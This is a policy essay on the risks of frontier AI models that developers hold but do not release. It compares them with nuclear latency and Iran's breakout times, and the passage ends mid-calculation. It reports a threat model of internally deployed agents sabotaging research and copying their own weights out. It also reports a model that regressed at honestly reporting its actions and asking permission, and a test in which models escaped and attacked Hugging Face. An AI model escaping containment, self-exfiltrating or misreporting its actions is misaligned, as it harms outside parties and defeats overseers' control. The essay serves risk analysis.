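# Does holding frontier AI capability without deploying it create risk?

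## What it means to hold an AI capability without deploying it

Frontier AI companies generally have stronger models in-house than any they offer to the public, usually because a developer tests a new model and uses it internally for some weeks or months before releasing it. During 2026 this practice became disputed, because some of the people who build these models began to doubt that the strongest ones should ever be released. The dispute is over how much catastrophic risk remains when a developer has a capability but withholds it.

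An Axios article of 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. These people said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, because the models have proved difficult and perhaps impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others question whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The sources are anonymous, so the article is better evidence that the debate exists than of how the models behave.

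Two public proposals followed within days. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that would, among other things, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, answered that no developer should use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. If the controls on a model are too unreliable for public use, he argues, they are far too unreliable for building its successor. So some insiders regard internal-only use as the cautious option, while Patel regards one kind of internal use as the most dangerous of all. They differ partly over risk and partly because "internal", "unreleased" and "not deployed" cover situations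 that have little in common.

### Training, weights and instances

A frontier AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. Engineers start with more or less random numbers, have the model predict what comes next in a text, and run an algorithm that adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Training occupies large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers only models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

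Training produces a file of weights, which does nothing by itself. To get an answer, an operator loads the weights onto chips and passes an input through them, a step engineers call inference. Each running copy of the model is an instance, and one file can supply as many instances as the operator's chips allow. An instance may answer one question and stop, or it may work as an agent, which means that software gives it tools such as a web browser and lets it take many steps towards a goal.

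Running a large model doesn't always require specialized chips. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. According to industry analyst Nick Patience's *Edition 15* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. At one byte per parameter, the file would be about 816 gigabytes, small enough for a portable drive. The strongest closed models may need much more hardware, but copying a model of any size costs far less than training it.

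A developer that trains a model therefore comes to hold three things, and it can give up one while keeping another.

- **Capability knowledge** is the methods, data recipes, experimental results and skills that would let someone build or rebuild the model, together with whatever the model has already discovered. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. Shutting that version down would not take the proof back.
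- **Weights** are the file. Whoever has it and enough chips can run the model, with or without any idea of how to train one. Someone who steals a closed model is in exactly that position.
- **Running instances** are the only one of the three that acts. They stop when the operator switches them off, which has no effect on the file or on what the staff know.

### Four conditions called non-deployment

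Writers on AI policy use "deployment" in two senses, sometimes within one document. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats deployment decisions as decisions to release systems to others, but also notes that the most advanced systems are often "deployed internally first". California's SB 53 uses the narrow sense, in which a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, so a model used only by the developer's employees is undeployed. Below, "internal deployment" means use by the developer and "release" means access for outsiders. A model that the public cannot use may be in any of four conditions.

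In the first case, the developer has deleted the weights and has only capability knowledge left. A hypothetical hard case is a developer that deletes a finished model but keeps a snapshot from late in its training. Training ordinarily produces such copies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic had "helpful only" snapshots of one model, without the usual safeguards, alongside the standard version during training. A developer that keeps any such copy still has stored weights, so it fits the first case only if it deletes near-equivalent copies too.

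The second condition is storage, in which the file of model weights exists but nobody runs it. This is hard to recognise from outside, as the case of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release because the model had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting. The cancellation means that customers will not get the model, but it does not show whether OpenAI deleted the weights, stored them or kept using the model internally. "Stored" is a sensible provisional label because cancelling a launch does not require deleting the weights, but it would be wrong if staff kept running the model.

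The third is internal deployment. Delaney and colleagues count both unreleased models and in-house versions of released ones that have extra capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters as internal use. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic's "Model 2" is a clear example, since staff used it heavily although the company had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Tests are harder to classify. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Although the purpose was evaluation, a test of this kind belongs under internal deployment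 because the instances were running and could reach real systems, and OpenAI's purpose made no difference to the company they attacked.

The fourth condition is limited release, in which selected outsiders have access and the public does not. When Fortune (2026) learned of Anthropic's Claude Mythos from leaked drafts in March 2026, "early access customers" were already trying it, so the model was in limited release before the company had announced it. Outside testers are a borderline group. SB 53 excludes access for evaluation from its definition of "deploy", but the developer does not employ these testers, so their access is more accurately described as a narrow limited release.

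Even these four labels are incomplete unless one specifies which uses they rule out, because a claim of non-deployment that names no class of uses is too vague to check. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Michael Parekh, 2026) describes a 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. During those two weeks the model is undeployed for that purpose, but the rule leaves Anthropic free to run it for others.

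### The argument that no release means no harm

The case for keeping a model internal draws much of its appeal from a short argument:

1. A model does harm only when someone uses it.
2. Outsiders do not use an unreleased model.
3. Therefore an unreleased model does no harm to outsiders.

The two premises show only that outsiders will not do harm with the model. The conclusion follows only if the developer's own use is also harmless to everyone else, a premise people rarely state.

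*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes current regulation as requiring little disclosure about internal development and use, with most obligations beginning at external release. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. But its public transparency reports are required only when a developer makes a model available to third parties.

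The best-known reply came in January 2025 from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three ways a model can harm the public without being released. METR accepts that checking each model before launch would be a reasonable way to manage the danger if AI resembled cars or toys and most of the danger fell on customers or came from them. It also accepts that such checks can prevent many harms, such as criminals' use of a public model for cybercrime.

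First, an intruder may steal the weights, or may steal the algorithmic secrets and train a similar model. Outsiders would then be using the unreleased model or a similar one, which contradicts the second premise. The weights and the secrets are different holdings, since a thief with the weights needs only chips, while a thief with the secrets also needs data and a training run.

The second channel is misuse by insiders. Employees may use a powerful model for their own ideological or practical ends, and METR adds that society probably does not want a few people deciding in secret how to use such systems. This risk is consistent with both numbered premises but contradicts the unstated premise that the developer's own use is harmless to others.

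METR's third channel is a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Agents running inside a company might sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside hardware or try to win human supporters, and METR thinks some of this could happen during training. Which premise is false depends on what "use" means. If using a model means directing it towards some end, the first premise is false, because the harm would come from something no person directed. If any running instance counts as use, the first premise holds and the unstated one is again false.

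METR's post describes mechanisms that were largely hypothetical at the time, and it doesn't estimate how likely they are. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) takes up much the same list, citing the post for the claim that internal deployments can pose unacceptable misuse, misalignment and security risks. The Hugging Face attack is a real instance of the third channel, but an imperfect example here because the models involved, according to the German broadcaster DW, included the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a more capable pre-release model. Booth describes the immediate consequences as limited.

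Showing one way that an unreleased model causes harm is enough to refute the claim that it does no harm, but not the weaker claim that it does less harm than a released one. Delaney and colleagues judge that stealing an internally deployed model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one, and may be harder. If they are right, theft remains a risk when a model is withheld, but that risk alone is not a reason to prefer release.

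The risks from these channels also end at different times. METR observes that the risks from internal use end when the developer stops using the model internally, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the developer has the weights without strong security. The following summary combines this with the four conditions.

| Condition | What the developer still holds | Channels that remain open |
|---|---|---|
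| Weights deleted | Capability knowledge | Theft of methods |
| Weights stored, not run | Knowledge and weights | Theft of methods or weights |
| Internal deployment | Knowledge, weights and in-house instances | Theft, insider misuse, unintended goals |
| Limited release | All of these, plus instances that serve partners | The same, plus misuse by partners |

The second row assumes that no one runs the stored weights. An employee with access to them may be able to start an instance, which would put the model in the third row even if no one else knows.

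### Breakout time and the nuclear comparison

How quickly a holder could leave one of these conditions matters as much as which condition it is in. A breakout is a move from a held capability to a usable one, especially in breach of an agreement, and breakout time is the time between deciding to make that move and having the usable capability. For a developer with only capability knowledge, it is the time needed to gather chips and data and train the model again. For a developer with stored weights and suitable chips at hand, it is only the time needed to load the weights onto the chips. A developer already running the model may need only a new instruction to break out into a further internal use. Other parties also care about the response window, which is the time between when they detect a breakout and when they can no longer undo its effect. A long breakout time does little to help them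 if they detect the breakout only at the end.

This vocabulary comes from nuclear policy, where nuclear latency means a state's technical ability to build nuclear weapons without having built them. People draw the comparison because in both cases someone has a dangerous ability and has so far refrained from using it, and everyone else must judge from outside how long that will last. They can also draw on evidence from the nuclear case, since states have been latent for decades and political scientists have studied how they and their rivals behaved. METR makes a narrower comparison to nuclear technology. It points out that society demands strong security from nuclear developers long before anyone deploys what they make, but it makes no claim about latent states.

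It is less clear which kind of AI developer resembles a latent nuclear state. A developer that has deleted its model's weights but kept the knowledge of how to train it seems fairly close, since it would have to build the model again. A developer with a finished model in storage may be more like a state that keeps an assembled bomb in a vault. Internal deployment is the hardest case to match, because an unreleased model can write code, prove theorems and help train its successor, while a stored bomb does no work for its owner.

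## What studies of nuclear latency found

Comparing AI developers with latent nuclear states requires knowing which states are latent, and political scientists' counts have differed by dozens of countries. Many industrial states could eventually build nuclear weapons, so Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, treats latency as a question of how quickly a government could develop one if it chose to, given its existing expertise and technology. Writers often call a state that could do so very quickly a threshold state, but they have not agreed on how few months would qualify.

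A state hedges when it develops nuclear technology so that it could build a bomb sooner if its security worsened, while leaving the decision to build one for later. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, counts Brazil, Germany, Japan and Spain among the hedgers. A state can also be latent without any sign of hedging. Belgium had run a small plutonium plant until 1974, so in the early 1980s it could plausibly have built a bomb as fast as Argentina. But Belgium no longer had an active programme, and Fuhrmann finds no indication that other governments were thinking about a Belgian bomb.

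### Which states could build a bomb quickly

Popular estimates of how many countries could build nuclear weapons tend to be too high. In September 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to produce nuclear weapons. He added that they would also need fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Sagan shows that people who repeated the remark often left out this condition. In 2005, for example, Greenpeace cited ElBaradei for the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months.

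Scholars made a similar mistake in their statistics. In a 1984 book, Stephen Meyer scored countries on indicators such as steel, nitric acid and electricity production. He could not directly measure whether a country had the right specialists, so he assumed it had nuclear engineers if it had operated a research reactor for three years. He assumed it had experts in explosives and electronics if it manufactured cars, or if it assembled cars and manufactured radios and televisions. He counted 34 states that could have built nuclear weapons in 1982. Richard Stoll later updated the data, assumed that any state could buy uranium on the world market, and counted 48 states for 1992.

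Sagan checked these lists against countries with well-known programmes. Stoll's list for 1992 omits North Korea, which had already removed fuel rods containing plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke revised the indicators in 2007, but they rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one in 2006. They also rated South Africa short of full capability, although it had built six bombs in the 1980s and still had at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

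Sagan argues that these scholars confused speed with self-sufficiency, meaning how far a state could run a long weapons programme without outside help. This led some scholars to conclude from the long lists that the technology had already spread too far for nuclear export controls to do much good. Sagan also criticises the engineers who estimate how long each technical step takes, because they often leave out politics, such as how urgently a leader wants the bomb and whether the state's bureaucracy can carry out the plan.

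Fuhrmann measures latency by whether a state can make fissile material. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant have civilian uses, so a state can build one without admitting to any interest in weapons. A state with enough fissile material must still build a working device and fit it to a missile or aircraft, but obtaining the material is by far the hardest step.

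According to historical averages that Fuhrmann cites, countries took about six years to show that they could enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and about ten to produce significant quantities of fissile material. Of 18 countries that pursued centrifuges, only seven succeeded. Those seven took an average of 15 years to build a large plant, and Iran took 21. A state with a working plant may therefore be more than a decade ahead of one that starts from nothing.

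The measure has exceptions. The United States had made little progress on enrichment or reprocessing when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, yet it had a bomb by July 1945. Fuhrmann thinks that a highly industrialised state without a plant for either might now build a bomb in under a year if it gave the project top national priority.

### How long Iran would need

The time a state needs also depends heavily on how much enriched uranium it has already made, as a calculation for Iran shows. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, which is 27.8 kilograms of uranium at the weapons-grade level of 90 per cent enrichment.

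Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium (the feed) and turns it into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of leftover material, called tails. If the shares of uranium-235 in the three are f, p and t, then:

work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Before June 2025 Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. With tails at 20 per cent, 48.6 kilograms of the 60 per cent material would yield the 27.8 kilograms of product and leave 20.8 kilograms of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 0.832 for the tails and 0.081 for the feed, so the separative work is 48.8 + 17.3 − 3.9, or about 62 units. Making the same product from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3 per cent, would take about 5,360 units.

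Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers let it enrich uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, which together could do perhaps 4,500 units of enrichment work a year. It also let Iran keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 per cent, which would have saved it some of the work. A plant of that size, running without interruption, would need the following times.

| Starting material | Work for one weapon's worth | Time needed |
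|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 5,360 units | About 14 months |
| Natural uranium plus the stock that the 2015 deal allowed | About 4,400 units | About 12 months |
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | About 62 units | About 5 days |

By the time Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, it had done almost 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Most of the effort comes at the start, when a plant has to process about six tonnes of natural uranium to get enough for one weapon. The last step, from 60 per cent to weapons grade, involves less than 50 kilograms of uranium.

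The negotiators of the 2015 deal wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, and the limits on centrifuges and uranium stock together roughly achieved that. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded both limits. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior US defence official, told Congress that Iran could produce that amount in about 12 days. The five days in the table is an idealised figure for a different plant and leaves out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and fill them with gas. Tech Times' *Iran Peace Deal Text Agreed* (2026) put Iran's stock at 440 kilograms. If all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, it would be enough for nine weapons on the same assumptions.

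None of these times includes building a usable weapon. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US military officer, said that Iran would need several more months to build a weapon after producing the material. Published "breakout times" for Iran usually stop at the material, so they are shorter than the full time to a usable capability. A government that wants to stop a bomb still has reason to watch when the material will be ready, because a few dozen kilograms of uranium are much easier to move and hide than an enrichment plant.

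Estimates of the full time needed to build a bomb vary widely, even for a country as open to inspection as Japan. According to Fuhrmann, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 1999 that Japan could have at least a crude bomb within a year. Some analysts think two years is more reasonable, and others say less than six months.

### How a state might deter attack without a bomb

In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked, and that other countries could prevent this by keeping the peace. Fuhrmann calls this strategy latent nuclear deterrence and has worked out when it should succeed. A deterrent threat works only if the defender has some ability to hurt its rival and might carry out the threat. The rival must also be assured that it will be spared if it holds back, since it has no reason to hold back if it expects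 to suffer anyway.

One of the three mechanisms Fuhrmann describes is deterrence by proliferation, in which a state threatens to build nuclear weapons if a rival does something it opposes. The rival would be worse off facing a nuclear-armed enemy, even one that never used its weapons. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, made this kind of threat in 1961 when he said that if Israel built atomic weapons, Egypt would get them too, whatever it took.

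In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to build a bomb during a conflict and then use it. A war can last long enough to make this possible. Iraq began a crash programme in August 1990, just after invading Kuwait, and hoped to have its first weapon by April 1991.

Deterrence by doubt depends on rivals being unsure whether a state already has a bomb. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition against Iraq in 1991, feared that Iraq might already have a nuclear device. The coalition launched its ground war anyway and won within days, weeks before Iraq's target date for having a bomb. The episode shows that doubt can worry a commander, but it is weak evidence that doubt deters an attack.

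| Mechanism | Threat | Delay before punishment | Effect of visible restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | To build nuclear weapons | Yes | Essential, because a rival that expects a bomb anyway has nothing to lose |
| Delayed attack | To build a weapon and use it | Yes | Helpful, because it lowers the risk of a preventive strike |
| Doubt | To use a weapon that may already exist | Uncertain | Harmful, because it reassures rivals that there is no bomb |

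All three mechanisms face the same problems, though not equally, and one is that punishment comes late. A leader planning an attack may not think far enough ahead to consider it, or may expect to win before the victim can build a nuclear weapon. Germany and the Soviet Union defeated Poland in little more than a month in 1939. Leaders also give less weight to distant punishment, especially if they expect to have left office by then. Fuhrmann thinks this matters less when the threat is a nuclear attack, which would be terrible even after a year's delay.

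The second problem is that carrying out the threat would also hurt the state making it. Nuclear weapons are expensive, and building them can bring sanctions and damage alliances. A state can also use this threat only once, and a rival who knows all this may not believe the threat.

The third problem is instability, because a rival that expects a state to build a bomb may attack first or start building its own. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered a preventive attack on another state's nuclear plants.

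Fuhrmann gives three conditions that make success more likely. One is that the state has an active enrichment or reprocessing programme that its rivals know about, which shortens the delay and makes the threat more convincing. Such a programme costs money and can bring severe foreign pressure, so other governments infer that a state willing to accept both is serious about keeping the option of a bomb. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the US ambassador warned in a cable that South Korea's whole security relationship with the United States was at risk.

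High stakes make the threat credible, because nobody expects a state to build nuclear weapons over a minor quarrel. In January 2006, for instance, Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace and Japan sent up fighters, but the incident was far too small to make a Japanese bomb likely.

The remaining condition is restraint, Fuhrmann's term for visibly not racing towards a bomb. A state can show restraint by joining and complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It can also avoid work that has no civilian purpose, such as preparing a nuclear test site. Restraint is necessary only for deterrence by proliferation, but it also makes a preventive attack or an arms race less likely.

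Japan fits this description well. It has the plants, belongs to the NPT and accepts IAEA inspections. In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann quotes an unnamed Japanese defence official who expected the country to begin building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil. A former defence minister called Japan's latency a tacit nuclear deterrent. But the United States has also promised to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so it is hard to tell from the absence of an attack how much Japan's own latency contributes.

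### Tests against the historical record

Many leaders have believed in latent deterrence. Fuhrmann cites a secret Brazilian document from 1978 that describes nuclear latency as increasing the country's bargaining power, and he finds similar views in Spain. These beliefs explain why governments want the technology, but the beliefs may be wrong. Officials who want money for a nuclear programme also have a motive to praise its benefits.

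To test these beliefs, Fuhrmann and his collaborators tried to identify every enrichment and reprocessing facility ever built, from laboratories to commercial plants. They found about 250 sites in 33 countries. In almost every year of the nuclear age, far more states had this technology than had nuclear weapons.

One of Fuhrmann's tests covers pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010. He examines whether two rivals' foreign policies move closer together or further apart after one of them becomes able to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. He measures the similarity of their policies by their votes at the United Nations, and he also codes whether the newly latent state was racing towards a bomb.

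Latent and non-latent states differ in wealth, alliances and much else, so comparing them directly would mislead. Fuhrmann therefore uses matching and weighting to find pairs of rivals that were otherwise similar. He then compares the change in alignment within pairs where one state became latent with the change over the same years in pairs where neither did. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of lasting differences between pairs and of trends that affect all pairs alike.

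Alignment between the rivals improved by 8 to 12 per cent when the newly latent state showed restraint, and the improvement lasted for at least six years. Alignment worsened by 10 to 32 per cent when that state was racing towards a bomb.

Fuhrmann found a similar difference between restrained and unrestrained programmes in other outcomes. Latent states with restrained programmes faced fewer international crises and could deter rivals from building nuclear weapons. Those allied with the United States also eventually received more American troops. Unrestrained programmes deterred conflict far less reliably and came with arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

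The voting result is only indirect evidence about war, because a rival may vote more like a latent state at the United Nations without becoming any less willing to threaten it. The result may also have another cause. If relations are already improving for some other reason, a government may restrain its programme and its rival may vote with it more often. The design cannot fully rule out such a change if it arrives at about the same time as the plant. The result is therefore stronger evidence that latency goes with better relations when a state shows restraint than that restraint causes the improvement.

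### Studies that found fewer benefits

Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark (2017) were more negative, concluding that latency invites coercion from other states without deterring it. In a passage Fuhrmann quotes, they write that "latency by itself provides few security benefits". They also conclude that latency does not broadly replace the deterrent effect of a working nuclear arsenal.

Part of the disagreement comes from what latent states are compared with. A latent state could deter much less than a nuclear-armed one and still deter more than it would with no nuclear technology. Fuhrmann accepts that critics may be right about the first comparison, but he is asking about the second.

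The studies also measure different outcomes. Studies of coercion measure what other states do to a latent state, such as threatening it or imposing sanctions, while Fuhrmann's test of rival pairs measures how closely the rivals' policies agree. A rival could vote with a latent state more often while also putting pressure on its nuclear programme. But the difference in outcomes cannot be the whole explanation, because Fuhrmann also reports fewer crises for restrained states.

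The treatment of restraint probably matters more. Fuhrmann criticizes earlier statistical studies, including one he wrote with Benjamin Tkach in 2015, for seeking a single effect of latency without identifying the conditions under which it deters. An average can hide opposite effects. If half of all latent states gained 10 per cent in alignment and the other half lost 20 per cent, a researcher who pooled them would report a 5 per cent loss and might conclude that latency is harmful. These numbers are hypothetical, and Mehta and Whitlark did not study alignment. Fuhrmann also doubts that the earlier studies can separate cause from correlation, a problem that his own design reduces but does not eliminate.

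Sorting states by restraint also has a drawback, because it requires judging what each government intended. The same enrichment plant can belong to a cautious hedger or to a government that has secretly decided to build a bomb, and the records needed to tell which may stay closed for decades. Rivals at the time have the same difficulty, which is one reason a state that sees itself as restrained may still face threats.

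Tristan Volpe (2017) adds that more latency can mean less bargaining power. A state that wants concessions in return for staying non-nuclear must convince others both that it could build a bomb and that it won't if they agree to its terms. With too little technology, its threat isn't credible. Once it can produce fissile material and make a weapon from it, others see a bomb as inevitable and doubt its promise not to build one. Volpe concludes that bargaining power peaks at a "sweet spot" in between.

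By contrast, Fuhrmann's theory predicts that states closer to a bomb generally have more influence. He argues that even an advanced state can reassure others through treaty commitments and by avoiding weapons work. Volpe agrees that treaties can signal restraint but thinks that once a state has produced fissile material, it would have to give up too much to make the signal convincing.

Volpe also mainly studies states that use their technology to win concessions, whereas Fuhrmann concentrates on how states prevent unwelcome changes such as an invasion. A short breakout time could help a state discourage an invasion and still make it harder to win concessions by promising not to build a weapon. Japan has had advanced plants for decades without persuading the world that a Japanese bomb is inevitable, which supports Fuhrmann. Iran's experience supports Volpe's view that reassurance can become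 difficult.

### The attacks on Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign in June 2025. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Another war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were again among the targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as a key reason for that war.

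In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed an initial agreement that called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026), but the conflict continued. At the start of November they were still negotiating an end to what Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026) called an eight-month war. Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026) reported further American strikes on 7 November. The next day Trump told CNN that renewed attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in the talks (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026).

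By then nobody outside Iran could say with confidence how much of its latency was left. The IAEA has been unable to return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and it cannot account for the highly enriched uranium. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant to the agency on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report from November in which the agency admits that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Murphy reports that the only inspections in the preceding quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

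Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, replies that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

The Israeli and American strikes on operating plants in 2025 count against one part of Fuhrmann's theory. He argues that working plants make preventive strikes less attractive, because an advanced programme has many dispersed sites, some perhaps secret, and because bombing an active plant could spread radioactive material. He writes that attackers tend to strike before a nuclear site is in operation. But another part of his argument looks stronger after the attacks. He expects material and equipment to be hard to find and expertise to survive bombing, and inspectors still cannot say where the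 uranium is.

The attacks count against the theory as a whole only if Iran's programme was restrained, because the theory gives restrained programmes a chance of deterring attack and predicts a danger of preventive attack against unrestrained ones. The evidence of restraint is mixed. Iran belonged to the NPT, had declared its plants and was not known to have assembled a weapon, but it had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, well beyond what ordinary power reactors use. Neither classification refutes Fuhrmann's theory, since he allows for failures even under good conditions. But classifying Iran as unrestrained only because it was attacked would make the theory impossible to test.

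The Iranian case shows that a short breakout time does not always protect a state from attack. It does not show how often latent states are attacked, and Iran is not typical of them because it had been in open conflict with both attackers for decades. The case also cannot show what would have happened if Iran had had no enrichment plants. Its enemies would have had less reason to attack in 2025, but Iran's latency may also have delayed an attack that they would otherwise have made years earlier.

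## What remains when only the knowledge is held

A developer that deletes a finished model, along with every late snapshot from its training, still has the training code, the data, and records of which settings worked and which failed. Its staff keep the skills they picked up on the project. They also know that a model that capable can be built, which nobody could be sure of before they trained it.

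The developer may also have kept the model's outputs, which can include ordinary answers as well as discoveries. Through a technique called distillation, engineers can train another model on these saved answers. A developer that deletes the weights but keeps millions of the model's worked solutions has kept some of its capability in another form.

### Whether a technology can be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could in a qualified sense be uninvented, although people often say they cannot be. Their argument is based on the role of tacit knowledge in weapons design. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains the idea using their definitions. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, so anyone can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge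 is skill that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. Designers pass it on by working alongside newcomers. If all weapons design stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, their skill would be lost. A later team might have every surviving document and still have to reinvent part of the work.

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, gives this argument some support. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that its physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought the design work would be so simple that he advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering problems that were harder than the physicists had expected.

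An American experiment of the 1960s points the other way. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory in California recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design. The experiment shows that novices can recover much of the theory from public documents, but nobody asked the three to make the parts or assemble a bomb, where tacit skill would matter most. Christopher Ford, a defence analyst quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back*, accepts that the basic knowledge may be impossible to erase, but thinks weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence".

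AI developers who kept only the knowledge would probably lose less ability than nuclear weapons makers would. A written procedure for shaping plutonium is useless without someone who can carry it out, whereas chips run training code directly. A developer that has saved its code, data and settings can repeat most of the job by running the same programs again. The files don't capture some skills, such as noticing early that a run is going wrong or guessing which experiment is worth running. But engineers also keep logs and discuss problems in writing, which preserves part of this skill.

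Developers guard these records more closely than they guard weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models with downloadable weights and found that none came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who downloads such a model can run and modify it, but would struggle to recreate it from scratch.

A more basic reason to doubt that deleting a model would uninvent it is that its developer usually goes on training others, so the staff keep practising the same skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies only if design work stops and no new generation learns it. The developer's remaining models may also be able to do some of the work. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more research into training methods, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*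 (2026). The whole industry would have to stop for years to achieve anything like uninvention. Similarly, Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making nuclear disarmament hard to reverse, because the materials and institutions have to go too.

### How long rebuilding would take

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the breakout time for a developer that has lost only its weights. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular company. Suppose the original training run took 10^26 arithmetic operations and the developer has 100,000 chips. Each chip does an effective 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which allows for time lost waiting for data. Then:

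time = 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

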